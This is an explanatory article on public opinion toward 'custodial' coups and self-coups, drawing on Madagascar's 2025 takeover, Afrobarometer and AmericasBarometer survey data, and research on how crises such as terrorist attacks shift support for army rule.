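# Public support for seizures of power that claim to be temporary custody

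## What is a custodial seizure, and what counts as supporting one?

A custodial seizure is an unconstitutional takeover whose leaders say they hold power temporarily, to protect the country or its democracy. Soldiers make this claim when they depose a government, and so do presidents who shut down their own parliaments. Citizens sometimes cheer, including some who tell interviewers that they want democracy and do not want military rule.

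Madagascar had a custodial seizure in October 2025. Young people had been protesting since 25 September, first over water and power cuts and later for the resignation of President Andry Rajoelina. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army corps for personnel and technical services, said they would refuse any order to shoot and joined the crowd in the capital, Antananarivo. Protesters called out "Thank you!", according to The Standard's *Madagascar soldiers join protestors* (2025). Three days later the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced on national radio that the army had taken power. Yet Afrobarometer's *In Madagascar, citizens want democracy but willing to accept military intervention* (2025) reports that 64% of Malagasy rejected military rule in a survey of late 2024, while 60% thought it legitimate for the army to take over when elected leaders abuse power.

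The legal position on the day of the announcement was confused. Rajoelina, who had already fled, declared the National Assembly dissolved. Taha's *Madagascar protests* (2025) reported that 130 members voted to impeach him anyway, well over the required two-thirds. Randrianirina then announced the takeover, and the army suspended the Senate, the electoral body and the High Constitutional Court. Later that day the court declared the presidency vacant and invited Randrianirina to fill it. He took the oath on 17 October and appointed a largely civilian cabinet to govern alongside a military-led committee, according to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025).

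### Coups, self-coups and the custodial claim

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state officials to remove the sitting government. This definition closely follows the one in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which is based on a comparison of fourteen earlier studies. The target has to be the chief executive, so Nepalese police who revolted over their food rations staged a mutiny, not a coup. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, which excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions. The act has to be illegal, though it need not be violent. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 did not attempt a coup, because he broke no law.

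Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a coup meets it. They still use it, and when they added the 29 August 2026 coup attempt in Niger to their data, they allowed themselves a week to record how it ended.

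The impeachment and the court's invitation raise the question of whether the takeover in Madagascar was a coup. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, raise the same question about Honduras, where the army flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009 and the Supreme Court approved. Madagascar is easier to classify because the colonel had announced that he held power, and the army had suspended the court, before the court offered him the presidency. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count it as a coup. The African Union suspended the country's membership, as Oelofse reported in *Madagascar's coup leader sworn in as president* (2025).

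A junta is a group of officers who govern after a coup. Randrianirina said his committee would draw its members from the army, the gendarmerie and the police and do the work of the presidency. It fits this definition even with civilian ministers serving alongside it.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office suspends the legislature, courts or constitution to rule without them. The standard example is Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data because nobody is trying to unseat the executive, and they removed 52 in the first round of checking. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, built a separate database for them. A self-coup is also sudden. Many elected leaders weaken their courts and parliaments gradually, through votes and decrees. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this "executive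 aggrandizement" and distinguishes it from the self-coup, in which the leader suspends the constitution all at once.

The oldest serious definition of a coup describes something closer to a custodial self-coup. Powell and colleagues recount that the French scholar Gabriel Naudé wrote in 1639 of bold acts that princes commit against the common law in desperate circumstances, for the general good. Army officers now usually offer this excuse, but it dates back at least to Naudé's time.

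Distinguishing a custodial claim from an open claim to permanent rule requires a stricter test than whether coup leaders say they act for democracy, because, as Powell and Thyne remark, they almost always do. Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) sorts the successful coups against democracies from 1958 to 2014 by the formal statement that followed each one. A coup is "promissory" if the coup makers promised elections and an eventual return to democracy. The rest fall into two groups. In some, the officers announced a revolutionary remaking of society under army rule, as in Burma in 1962. In others, they gave their reasons for the coup, or spoke of law and order, but did not say what would come next, as in Chile in 1973. About a third of the coups before the end of the Cold War were promissory, compared with 11 of the 13 after it.

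Custodial seizure is a slightly broader category than promissory coup. It also includes self-coups and seizures by rulers who say they will leave once the danger has passed but do not promise an election. These rulers set no date for leaving, but they still describe their power as temporary. A seizure does not qualify if the ruler says nothing about the future.

Randrianirina's claim was fully custodial. He said the army had stepped in because "the country was on the brink of collapse", and he and his government promised elections in 18 to 24 months, as Camino Gonzalez (2025) reported in *Madagascar military leader to become transitional president*. Oelofse quotes him telling reporters, "Madagascar has not chosen a military regime."

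The definition depends on what the people seizing power say at the time, whatever they privately intend, and past cases give little reason to believe them. Bermeo tracked what followed twelve promissory coups from 1990 to 2012. Honduras held an election within five months, while Fiji went more than six years without one after its 2006 coup. In Haiti, the general in charge called his 1991 coup "a correction of the democratic process", but the promised election never took place, and a foreign intervention restored the president. Coup makers or their preferred candidates won half of the later elections that Western observers found acceptable. Yekple and Mitkov think matters have worsened since 2020, with longer transitions and officers who no longer promise a return to elected government.

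In Madagascar the promise may not be kept. The two years, counted from the swearing-in, end in October 2027. The official timetable sets a constitutional referendum between May and July of that year and a presidential election by the end of the year. But the new constitution depends on a national consultation, and the council of churches running it plans to publish the results only after May. By November 2026 politicians were presenting the referendum as the main vote of 2027, and a presidential election that year looked less likely, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026).

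### Four things that go by the name of support

A journalist who writes that the public "supports" a takeover may be relying on any of four different kinds of evidence. Regime preference is what a person says about a form of government in general. Conditional tolerance is saying that a takeover would be legitimate under a stated condition. Event approval is support for one actual takeover, measured shortly before or after it. Behaviour is what people do, such as joining the crowd, blocking the road or staying at home.

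The best-known question about conditional tolerance comes from Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion across Africa. Respondents choose between a statement that the armed forces "should never intervene in the country's political process" and one that they may legitimately take control "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends" (wording from Yekple and Mitkov). The table shortens that question and adds one for each of the other meanings. The answers are those of Hanta, an invented shopkeeper in Antananarivo, a week after the takeover.

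| What the question measures | Sample question | Hanta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regime preference | Do you approve or disapprove of the army governing the country? | Disapprove |
| Conditional tolerance | May the army take control if elected leaders abuse their power, or should it never intervene? | It may |
| Event approval | Do you support or oppose the army's removal of the president last week? | Support |
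| Behaviour | In the past month, did you join any gathering for or against the takeover? | No |

A newspaper could quote Hanta's first answer to show that she rejects the army, or her third to show that she backs it. She sees no conflict between them. She wants elected governments, but she believes that the last president robbed the public and that no court would ever have removed him, and she expects the soldiers to be gone in two years. She stayed at home because the police were firing tear gas and she had a shop to mind. Her views are not unusual. The share of Malagasy who rejected military rule and the share who accepted a takeover against abusive leaders add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have given both answers.

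Suppose an interviewer returns late in 2026, when the election date has begun to slip. Hanta might now say she opposes the takeover, even though her first two answers haven't changed. A year on, allAfrica reported that a leading young activist, Mihary Rakotondravelo, was also dissatisfied, complaining that the protesters' basic demands had still not been met. A neighbour might agree that the army may remove abusive leaders but have opposed this coup because he thought Rajoelina was merely incompetent. The conditional question asks people to suppose that the leader is guilty, but in a real takeover people usually disagree about that.

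None of the four sample questions includes a deadline for the soldiers to give up power, though the promise to do so is central to a custodial seizure. Afrobarometer has since added a question about how soon civilian rule should return, which comes closer to measuring support for temporary custody than any question in the table.

Of the four, behaviour is the easiest to film but the hardest to interpret. A crowd of thousands in a country of 30 million people is small and self-selected, and those who stay at home may be content, frightened or busy. A head count in a square therefore cannot establish what the country thinks, although a crowd can have the power to strongly influence what soldiers dare to do.

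### Who answers, and whether they mean it

The quality of a survey figure depends mostly on how researchers find respondents. For a national face-to-face sample, they pick small areas at random, in proportion to population, then households within each area and one adult within each household. Nearly every adult has a known chance of selection, and 1,200 interviews give a margin of error of about three percentage points, or slightly more because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The method is slow and expensive, and few organisations can manage it in the week after a coup.

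A phone survey can start within days. Interviewers dial random numbers or call back people from an earlier survey, and they miss anyone who has no phone or does not pick up. This is a serious gap in a country like Madagascar, where, according to Oelofse, only 36% of people have access to electricity. The people missed are likely to be poorer and more rural than those reached.

Respondents in an opt-in online sample volunteer, often for a small payment, so nobody can calculate a given citizen's chance of taking part. The pollster can weight the answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the census on age, sex or region. But weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured, such as a keener interest in politics. An opt-in poll showing 70% approval of a coup is therefore weak evidence that 70% of the country approves.

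Opt-in samples are more useful for survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a question or story and differences in their answers show the effect of the wording. Imagine 1,200 people who read about a colonel deposing a president. Half of them also read that he has promised elections within 18 months. If 46% of that half approve and 40% of the others do, the promise seems to have added six points. Chance alone could produce a gap of about five and a half points between groups of that size, so the result is only just statistically significant. The comparison is valid even if the sample is unrepresentative, because both halves are unrepresentative in the same way. However, the promise might have a larger or smaller effect on people outside the sample, and reading about a coup is a milder experience than living through one.

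All of these methods assume that people say what they think. In preference falsification, people give an answer they don't believe because the true one seems dangerous or shameful. Yekple and Mitkov report that Burkina Faso's junta has forcibly conscripted critics, so a villager there who suspects that an interviewer works for the state has a strong reason to praise the army. Preference falsification can also make support look lower than it is, because someone living under an elected government may not admit to an educated interviewer that they would welcome a coup.

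The list experiment is a way around this. The researcher reads out a list of statements and asks how many are true of the respondent, never which ones. Suppose 500 people, chosen at random from the sample, hear three harmless items:

- I listen to the radio most days.
- I have travelled outside my region this year.
- I belong to a sports club.

Another 500 people hear the same three statements and a fourth: "I want the army to give up power now." The first group reports an average of 1.4 true statements each, and the second reports 1.7. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups' answers on the harmless statements differ only by chance. The difference of 0.3 therefore comes from the fourth statement, which means an estimated 30% of people want the army to give up power now. If only 12% say so when asked directly, an estimated 18% are hiding it.

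The method protects individuals because an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive item is one of the two. An answer of "four" does reveal it, so a careful designer picks harmless items that few people can all claim. The method also assumes that the sensitive item does not change how people count the others, but a frightened respondent may well understate the total. Protecting respondents this way makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group, the true share in this example, estimated at 30%, could plausibly be anything from 19% to 41%.

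## How many Africans would accept a takeover if elected leaders abuse power?

About half say they would when an interviewer asks. Afrobarometer interviewed 53,444 adults in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023, in the ninth round of its surveys. For the first time, it asked them to choose between two statements: that the army "should never intervene in the country's political process", or that it may legitimately seize power "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends". According to Afrobarometer's *African insights 2024* (2024), 53% chose the second statement and 42% the first. The remaining 5% picked neither or had no opinion.

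Afrobarometer's 53% average gives each country the same weight, whatever its population, so Seychelles, where 22% would accept a takeover, counts as much as Nigeria, where 41% would. Mali had the highest figure at 82%, followed by Tunisia at 72%, with Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea and Tanzania just below 70%. By contrast, 65% of Moroccans and 64% of Ugandans said the army should never intervene. In *Governance trends in Africa* (2024), Asunka and Gyimah-Boadi, Afrobarometer's chief executive and the chair of its board, counted 23 countries in which most people would accept a takeover.

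Soldiers already held power when Afrobarometer interviewed Malians and Guineans in mid-2022, so some may have hidden their opposition. That cannot explain the figures for Niger (67%) and Gabon (66%), where Afrobarometer finished its interviews before the coups.

*Unpacking how Africans feel about military regimes*, a newspaper column in Graphic Online, puts acceptance at 51% in the tenth round, in 2024 and 2025, across the 36 countries whose data were public. Afrobarometer's own key findings on democracy from that round cover military rule but leave out the takeover question, so there is no official average for comparison. The column's other figures are close to Afrobarometer's. It reports that 66% of people disapprove of military rule, against Afrobarometer's 65% in 38 countries, and its ninth-round figure for Ghana, 40%, is the same as Afrobarometer's. The 51% is therefore probably right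 to within about a point.

The fall from 53% to 51% means little because the set of countries also changed. Acceptance changed much more in some countries, rising from 40% to 51% in Ghana and from 53% to 61% in South Africa. In Madagascar it fell from 64% to 60%, but chance alone could produce a difference of about that size between two samples of 1,200. These are the latest complete results, as Afrobarometer began its eleventh round only in July 2026.

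### Rejecting army rule and accepting a takeover

Africans answer differently when asked about forms of government. Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser (2026) report in *Democracy* that 64% of people in the tenth round preferred democracy to any other system. Large majorities also rejected one-person rule (79%), one-party rule (76%) and military rule (65%). The researchers count someone as having a full "demand for democracy" only if that person passes all four tests, and just 36% do, because many people make one exception and they don't all make the same one. The share who pass all four runs from 8% in Mali to 64% in Zambia.

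Rejection of military rule has fallen by 11 percentage points in a decade. Most of the drop seems to have come between Afrobarometer's eighth round, which ended in 2021, and its ninth, when rejection fell by 10 points in the 30 countries it had followed since 2011. The continental average has hardly moved since. Afrobarometer had not yet asked about acceptance of takeovers, so we cannot tell whether it jumped at the same time.

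Mattes and colleagues give three reasons for the wider decline in demand for democracy. Commitment fell most steeply in groups that used to be strongly pro-democratic. Many of those groups also shrank, which lowers the national average even if nobody changes their mind. The third reason, which they think is perhaps the most important, is that people of all kinds now judge their governments' performance more harshly. The evidence for this third reason is a correlation in Afrobarometer's *International Day of Democracy* analysis of 50,961 interviews, and people who have lost faith in democracy for other reasons may also rate their government lower. It also explains regime preference, which can change without a change in people's views on takeovers.

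How widely a country's people reject military rule is a poor guide to whether they would accept a takeover against abusive leaders. In the ninth round, 90% of Zambians rejected military rule, the highest share in any country surveyed, yet 53% would have accepted such a takeover, so at least 43% must have given both answers. In Uganda, 87% rejected military rule, but only 33% would have accepted a takeover.

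Across all 39 countries, Afrobarometer found that 30% of respondents opposed military rule but would accept a takeover, while another 20% favoured military rule and would accept a takeover. Using the same survey, Yekple and Mitkov write that 56% of those who oppose military rule would support a coup against leaders who abuse their power. This is hard to reconcile with Afrobarometer's breakdown. If 66% of people oppose military rule, and 30% oppose it but would accept a takeover, then 45% of opponents (30 out of 66) would accept one.

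Yekple and Mitkov may have arrived at 56% by swapping the two groups. Of the 53% who would accept a takeover, about 57% oppose military rule, and rounding could explain the one-point difference. Or they may have reported acceptance among the whole public after excluding people with no opinion, which also comes to 56%. It is safer to say that a little under half of those who reject army government would still accept a takeover against abusive leaders.

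Two more of their figures differ from Afrobarometer's. They put overall acceptance at 54%, compared with Afrobarometer's 53%, without explaining how they weighted the answers. Afrobarometer interviews 2,400 people in some countries and 1,200 in others, so weighting every respondent equally, instead of every country, could easily produce a one-point difference. They also report that more than half the populace supports such coups in fourteen countries, while Afrobarometer's figure is 23. That sentence comes directly after the one about people who oppose military rule. The number is plausible if it counts countries where most opponents of military rule would accept a takeover, but much too low if it refers to whole populations.

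### How long the soldiers may stay

In the tenth round Afrobarometer added a question about what should happen after a takeover. Interviewers asked respondents to suppose that the army did one day intervene, and offered three statements:

- The military should always restore civilian rule as soon as possible.
- The military should plan a gradual transition for when the country is ready, which might take a year or several years.
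- The military should rule for as long as it thinks best for the country.

In Madagascar, a year before the colonel's takeover, 45% chose the first statement, 35% the second and 20% the third. (*Les Malgaches rejettent le régime militaire, mais restent ouverts à une intervention* (Rafidimanana, 2025) gives 44% for the first because of rounding.) Four in five Malagasy therefore wanted civilians back in charge eventually. The published totals do not establish that the 60% who would accept a takeover want a short one, because interviewers also put the question to the 40% who said the army should never intervene.

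Of the 1,200 Malagasy in the sample, about 720 would accept a takeover and 480 would not. About 540 want civilian rule back as soon as possible, 420 want a gradual transition and 240 would leave it to the soldiers. Even if all 240 in the last group would accept a takeover, 480 others would accept one and want it to end, so at least 40% of Malagasy adults hold both views. People who oppose any takeover would presumably want one reversed quickly, and if all 480 of them chose "as soon as possible", only 60 of the 540 who chose it would accept a takeover. The share of Malagasy who would accept a takeover and want the soldiers out at once could therefore be anything from 5% to 45%.

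The same three answers are available for five other countries: the Gambia (World Bank, *Military intervention and restoration of civilian rule*), Kenya (IHSN, *Military intervention and restoration of civilian rule*), Cameroon (World Bank, *Intervention militaire et restauration du régime civil*), Namibia (Afrobarometer, 2025) and South Africa (Afrobarometer, *Withdrawing from democracy*). The figures for the first four countries are raw counts, which may differ slightly from weighted results.

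| Country | As soon as possible | Gradual transition | As long as the army thinks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 57% | 30% | 9% |
| Kenya | 49% | 33% | 13% |
| Madagascar | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Cameroon | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| Namibia | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| South Africa | 32% | 34% | 27% |

In all six countries, most people want civilian rule restored. Yekple and Mitkov found the same in the 22 countries they analysed, where a large majority of those who back intervention want the army to hand power to another elected government. In Namibia, a further 11% rejected all three statements, possibly because they did not want to discuss the terms of a coup.

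Graphic Online's column gives separate figures for people who would accept a takeover, which the Malagasy totals do not. Across 36 countries, 70% of this group wanted a return to civilian rule, gradually or immediately, nearly the same as the 71% of all respondents who did.

Only 920 of the 2,400 Ugandans surveyed by Afrobarometer (2025) answered that country's version of the question about how soon civilian rule should return, probably the ones who had said a takeover could be legitimate. Of those, 31% wanted civilian rule back as soon as possible, 42% preferred a gradual transition and 26% would let the soldiers decide. If only those respondents were asked, Ugandans who would accept a takeover are less eager for a quick return to civilian rule than the general public of Kenya or the Gambia.

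A reasonable estimate is that about a third of African adults would accept temporary custody by an army when elected leaders abuse their power, although the share varies greatly from country to country. If 51% would accept a takeover and 70% of them want civilian rule afterwards, then about 36% of adults accept temporary custody. Another 15% would accept a takeover without choosing a return to civilian rule. In the ninth round, a similar share, 30%, would accept a takeover while opposing military rule.

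Many of that third would give the army considerable discretion over the transition. A transition "when the country is ready" has no end date, and in practice the officers would decide when the country was ready. Colonel Randrianirina's promise of elections within two years fits the second statement, but so would a promise of elections within five. Even the first statement depends on what the soldiers consider possible.

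### The age gap

Young adults are more willing than their elders to accept a takeover. In the ninth round, 56% of people aged 18 to 35 would have accepted one, compared with 47% of those over 55. Yekple and Mitkov report 58% among those aged 18 to 25. The gap matters because the continent's median age is about 19. It does not come from a general dislike of democracy, since 64% of the young prefer democracy and 65% reject military rule, both within about four points of the oldest group.

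Afrobarometer suggests that older people remember living under juntas. That is probably part of the reason for the age gap, but such memories should affect views of army government most, and the age groups differ by only four points there, compared with nine on takeovers. Asunka and Gyimah-Boadi note that young people also trust the army less than their elders do. The young are more likely to think that most or all officials in the presidency are corrupt (40%, against 32% of the over-55s). To someone who believes that, the condition in the takeover question may sound like a description of the present government.

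A single survey cannot show whether today's young people will keep these views as they age, and the two rounds of answers collected so far are too few to track a generation over time.

### A reset, or an easy question?

Yekple and Mitkov think Africans want soldiers to press a "reset button" by removing the worst offenders, restoring fair competition and then leaving. Asunka and Gyimah-Boadi similarly describe tolerance of intervention as a reaction to elected leaders' failures more than an attraction to military rule. Both pairs can cite the overlap with regime preference as support, and Yekple and Mitkov can also cite the answers on duration.

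A sceptic would say that the takeover question makes agreement too easy. The second statement assumes the leaders are guilty. It does not mention that people might die, that the officers might stay for a decade, or that a court or an election might remove the same leaders lawfully. The alternative rules out takeovers in every case, so someone who could imagine approving of a coup only against a president who was massacring voters cannot honestly choose it, and is counted in the same 53% as someone who would welcome a coup over a corrupt road contract. Yekple and Mitkov say that abuse of power usually means rigged elections, broken constitutions and repression, but the question does not define the term, and respondents could just as well take "for their own ends" to mean embezzlement.

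Some evidence suggests that people answer these questions loosely. Africa in Fact's *Familiarity breeds acceptance* reports that 28% of respondents in the ninth round approved of army government. Only 20% both approved of it and would accept a takeover against abusive leaders. So up to 8% approved of army government but did not agree that the army may take over when leaders abuse their power. A few of them may have had no opinion on takeovers, but the rest hold views that are difficult to reconcile.

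The question's wording cannot fully explain the results. People in Seychelles and Mali heard the same two statements, in translation, but acceptance differed by 60 points. Ghanaians heard the same statements in 2022 and 2024, and acceptance rose by 11 points. Wording that invites acceptance can raise the figure everywhere, so the 53% is a doubtful measure of how many people would back a real coup, but comparisons between countries and over time are more reliable.

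In Graphic Online's analysis, 62% of those who would accept a takeover prefer democracy, nearly the same share as in the public at large. One would expect this whether they were democrats who wanted a reset or ordinary respondents who had agreed with a reasonable-sounding sentence, so the finding does not help decide between the two readings, although it seems to favour the first.

The duration question is better evidence. Its third statement is just as easy to agree with, since it has the soldiers ruling for as long as they think "best for the country", but most people still rejected it. Respondents who were merely being agreeable would have chosen it more often. This is a good reason to think that people really do want army rule to end, even if they are less willing to see it begin than their answers suggest.

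Disappointment with elected leaders doesn't explain support for military rule well in South Africa. In 2025, Afrobarometer found that 49% of South Africans approved of the army coming in to govern and 42% opposed it. Only 9% approved in 2002. Approval barely differs between people who are satisfied with democracy or the government's handling of the economy and those who aren't. It differs much more by trust in the army, with 59% of those who trust it approving of military rule, against 28% of those who don't. Many South Africans seem to like the idea of the army in government for its own sake.

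Coup histories across the continent also cast doubt on whether supporters want only a brief correction. An analysis in Africa in Fact compared approval of military rule across the 39 countries with the number of coups each had experienced since 1950, controlling for age, education, poverty, national income and level of democracy. Each additional successful coup was associated with about 9% higher odds of greater approval, while failed coups had no clear effect. People who wanted only a brief correction might be expected to turn against the army after seeing officers overstay, but approval was not lower where more coups had succeeded. Some respondents may have expressed approval out of fear, since several of the countries with the most coups were under juntas at the time of the interviews. The army's popularity may also have come first, because officers are more likely to attempt a coup, and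 to succeed, where the public already thinks well of them.

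## Which crises make people more willing to accept a takeover?

Far more people say that corruption or crime would justify a coup than say unemployment would. But these answers are about hypothetical crises, and it is harder to establish whether living through a crisis changes people's minds. The best evidence is on terrorist attacks, which seem to raise support for army rule, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

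Much of what we know about how people respond to imagined crises comes from the AmericasBarometer, a survey that Vanderbilt University's LAPOP Lab has run across the Americas since 2004. Like Afrobarometer's takeover question, it measures whether people would tolerate a takeover under certain conditions, but each question covers only one crisis. Interviewers ask whether a military coup would be justified "when there is a lot of crime" or "when there is a lot of corruption". In 2008 they also asked about high unemployment, high inflation and frequent protests. None of these five questions is about a stolen or cancelled election.

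### Crime and corruption in the Americas

The share of people who say a crisis would justify a coup varies widely between countries. In 2008, 36% of Uruguayans and 71% of Guyanese said that a lot of crime would justify one, according to Pérez's *Crime and Support for Coups in Latin America* (2009). The share who said corruption would justify a coup ranged from 21% in Argentina to 58% in Belize in 2010, according to Bell's *When Do High Levels of Corruption Justify a Military Coup?* (2012), and from 20% in Uruguay to 53% in Peru in 2021, according to Grujic's *Spotlight on Tolerance for Military Coups in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2022).

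Support for a coup varies more by country than by the crisis named in the survey question. *Should We Be Alarmed That One-in-Four U.S. Citizens...* (Zechmeister 2018) reports the share of people who would justify a coup over crime and over corruption in 18 countries in 2016 and 2017. In 13 of them, more people would justify a coup over crime than over corruption, but the two shares differed by no more than nine points in any country. Support for a coup over crime differed by as much as 36 points between countries, from 23% in the United States to 59% in Jamaica.

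Actual levels of corruption explain little of this variation. Bell compared the 2010 answers with Transparency International's corruption ratings for each country and found only a weak correlation (-0.28, where -1 would mean a perfect correlation between more corruption and more tolerance of coups). Uruguay had one of the cleanest ratings and Venezuela had the worst, yet 34% of Uruguayans and 33% of Venezuelans would have justified a coup.

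Tolerance of coups has fallen over time. Across Latin America and the Caribbean, the share of people who would justify a coup over corruption fell from 52% in 2004 to 37% in 2018/19, then rose to 40% in 2021. LAPOP changed its interviewing method in 2021, so the small rise may not be real. Tolerance of a coup over crime fell between 2008 and 2016/17 in all twelve countries for which Pérez and Zechmeister both give figures. In Honduras, where the army removed the president in 2009, it dropped from 65% to 37%. It fell just as far in Nicaragua, which had no coup, so the experience of a coup may not explain the drop in Honduras.

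### What people imagine when they hear "a lot of corruption"

Zechmeister wanted to know whether Americans who justified a coup had understood the question. In October 2013, LAPOP recruited 996 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the question. Some versions specified that the military would take power from the US government, or that it would remove the president by force. Everyone answered for all three crises.

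| Wording | High unemployment | A lot of crime | A lot of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7% | 20.0% | 45.5% |
| Adds "over the U.S. government" | 4.3% | 19.2% | 51.5% |
| Adds "by removing the president by force" | 4.2% | 12.3% | 49.2% |
| Adds both | 6.3% | 17.4% | 50.0% |

The fuller descriptions made little difference. Only one of the nine comparisons with the standard wording was statistically significant: the figure for crime fell from 20.0% to 12.3% when the question mentioned removing the president by force. With nine comparisons, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The version with both additions, which should have been the hardest to misunderstand, produced no significant change.

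Support varied much more by crisis than by wording. About 5% of respondents would justify a coup over unemployment, just under 20% over crime and nearly 50% over corruption. But the experiment used an opt-in sample, and it probably exaggerates how much worse Americans consider corruption than crime. In LAPOP's nationally representative 2017 US survey, the figures were 23% for crime and 28% for corruption, a much smaller gap. The experiment's low figure for unemployment is harder to check because LAPOP has since dropped that question from its main survey.

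Zechmeister suspects that the crises also differ in how bad people imagine them to be. High unemployment is familiar, while "a lot of corruption" may make people imagine a government that has stopped functioning. If so, the experiment compares a mild economic crisis with an extreme political one. For a fair comparison, it would need to describe a depression as severe as the imagined corruption.

### Victims of crime and bribery

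Crime victims were only slightly more tolerant of a coup than other people. In 2008, 54.4% of them said crime would justify one, compared with 52.0% of everyone else. People who felt unsafe in their neighbourhoods were also somewhat more tolerant. Trust in the armed forces predicted tolerance of a coup much better than being a victim or feeling unsafe did.

Bell found that people who had paid bribes to officials such as police officers or school staff were more likely to justify a coup, especially if they had paid several kinds of bribe. People who thought corruption was common were no more likely to justify one than people who thought it was rare, and those who believed the government was fighting corruption were less likely to justify a coup. Bell calls bribery the single greatest predictor, but age and education have larger coefficients in the same model.

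None of this proves that paying a bribe turns anyone against elected government. Bell quotes the political scientist Mitchell Seligson's warning that officials may pick their targets by party, sparing the government's friends and "taxing" its enemies. In that case, people would be asked for bribes because they were already hostile to the government. Separating cause from correlation requires a crisis that affects some people and not others, more or less by chance.

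### Terrorist attacks in Burkina Faso

Zagré (2025) looked for such a crisis in Burkina Faso, where jihadist groups have killed thousands and driven about two million people from their homes. Simply comparing attacked places with peaceful ones would be misleading, because attackers choose their targets, and opinion in those places may already have been different. But whether a particular attack succeeds depends partly on luck. A bomb may fail to explode for reasons that have nothing to do with local views on army rule. Zagré's method has five steps:

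1. Sort the recorded jihadist attacks into successes and failures. A bombing succeeds if the device goes off, and an assassination succeeds if the target dies.
2. Count a department (a small administrative district) as hit in any year with at least one successful attack.
3. Match the departments to Afrobarometer interviews from six surveys between 2008 and 2022.
4. For each year, compare departments hit for the first time with those not yet hit, either because every attack there had failed or because there had been none.
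5. Subtract the change in opinion in the second group from the change in the first, and average the results over all the years.

If approval of army rule rose from 40% to 47% in newly hit departments and from 40% to 46% in the others, the estimated effect of a successful attack would be one percentage point. The other six points would not count as an effect of the attack, because approval rose by that much in the other departments too.

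Zagré found that approval of army rule rose by one point after an attack, while support for democracy fell by 0.91 points. Opinion did not clearly change in the year of the attack. The effect appeared a year later, lasted into the second year and faded after about three years. Before the attacks, opinion in the two groups of departments had mostly moved in parallel, as the method requires. Zagré also shuffled the attack dates 700 times, and these false dates produced effects centred on zero.

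The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Zagré codes each person's approval of army rule as 0 or 1, so in an ordinary linear model a coefficient of 1.00 would mean a rise of 100 percentage points. One version of the analysis gives 3.27 for the second year, which would be a rise of 327 points and is impossible. Zagré reads the coefficients as percentage points, but the margin of error would then be about half a point either way, which is narrower than about 11,000 survey responses should give.

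The result also depends on what counts as an attack. Zagré counts cases where jihadists looted or destroyed property. Without them, the average effect on approval of army rule is about half as large and no longer statistically significant, and the second-year effect disappears. With a different database of attacks, approval rises in the year of the attack, drops the year after and then rises again.

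The departments also differed in more than luck. Those with a successful attack suffered an average of 7.7 attacks a year, compared with 1.0 where every attack failed, so the comparison is also between heavy and light violence. Zagré adjusts for this, but the adjustment may not remove the effect completely.

### A national rise of 28 points

Across Burkina Faso, approval of army rule rose from 42% in 2012 to 70% in 2022. A one-point effect in the affected departments that faded after three years cannot account for that rise. Terrorism may still have mattered, because Zagré's method cannot detect an effect that the whole country shares. If news of massacres in the north made people in every department 20 points more favourable to the army, the subtraction in the last step would remove all 20. Zagré adjusted for attacks in neighbouring departments, but not for news people heard on the radio.

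The timing of the 2022 survey may also explain its results. Soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, that January, and a second coup took place while Afrobarometer was interviewing, according to Africa in Fact's *Citizen perspectives on security, the state and military rule*. Some respondents may have placed their hopes in the new rulers, and others may have been afraid to criticise them.

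Approval of army rule can also rise sharply where there is no junta to fear. In neighbouring Niger, it rose from 32% in 2020 to 50% in 2022, while an elected president was still in office (Tuki 2023, *What does the population in Niger think about a military government?*). Worsening insecurity is a plausible cause. Niger also had a jihadist insurgency, and half of the violent incidents recorded there between 1997 and 2021 took place in 2020 and 2021.

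Studies that cover more countries suggest people blame the government for attacks. In sub-Saharan Africa, support for the ruling party drops by five to six percentage points after a local terrorist attack, according to *The Leverage of Terrorists on Democratic Regimes*, which compares people interviewed just before an attack with people interviewed in the same area shortly after. In *The Impact of Terrorism on Democratic Support in Africa*, Yameogo and Neundorf (2025) also used the timing of Afrobarometer interviews and found that terrorism consistently reduces support for democracy, especially in poorer countries and those with stronger liberal institutions. Young and old people changed their views more than the middle-aged.

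People who turn against a ruling party, or even against democracy, do not necessarily welcome a coup. A voter who blames the president for an attack can wait for the next election. Findings about armed conflict in general are also less consistent than those about terrorism, and in some African data violence is associated with higher support for democracy.

### Poverty, education and past coups

Poor people are not consistently more willing to accept a takeover. Tuki scored 1,200 Nigeriens interviewed in 2022, the year before the coup, from 0 to 20 by how often they had gone without food, clean water, medicine, cooking fuel or a cash income. The most deprived were less willing than the rest to accept a takeover against leaders who abuse their power. In one model, someone who scored 14 was about ten percentage points less likely to accept such a takeover than someone who scored 6. The link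 between deprivation and approval of army government in general was weak and mostly not statistically significant.

Tuki suggests that poor people value their civil liberties because they have little else, but the survey does not test that idea. Tuki also reports that support for the army was higher in regions with more violent conflict. That result deserves little weight because the model already adjusts separately for each of Niger's eight regions, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a region's violence from the effects of everything else about the region.

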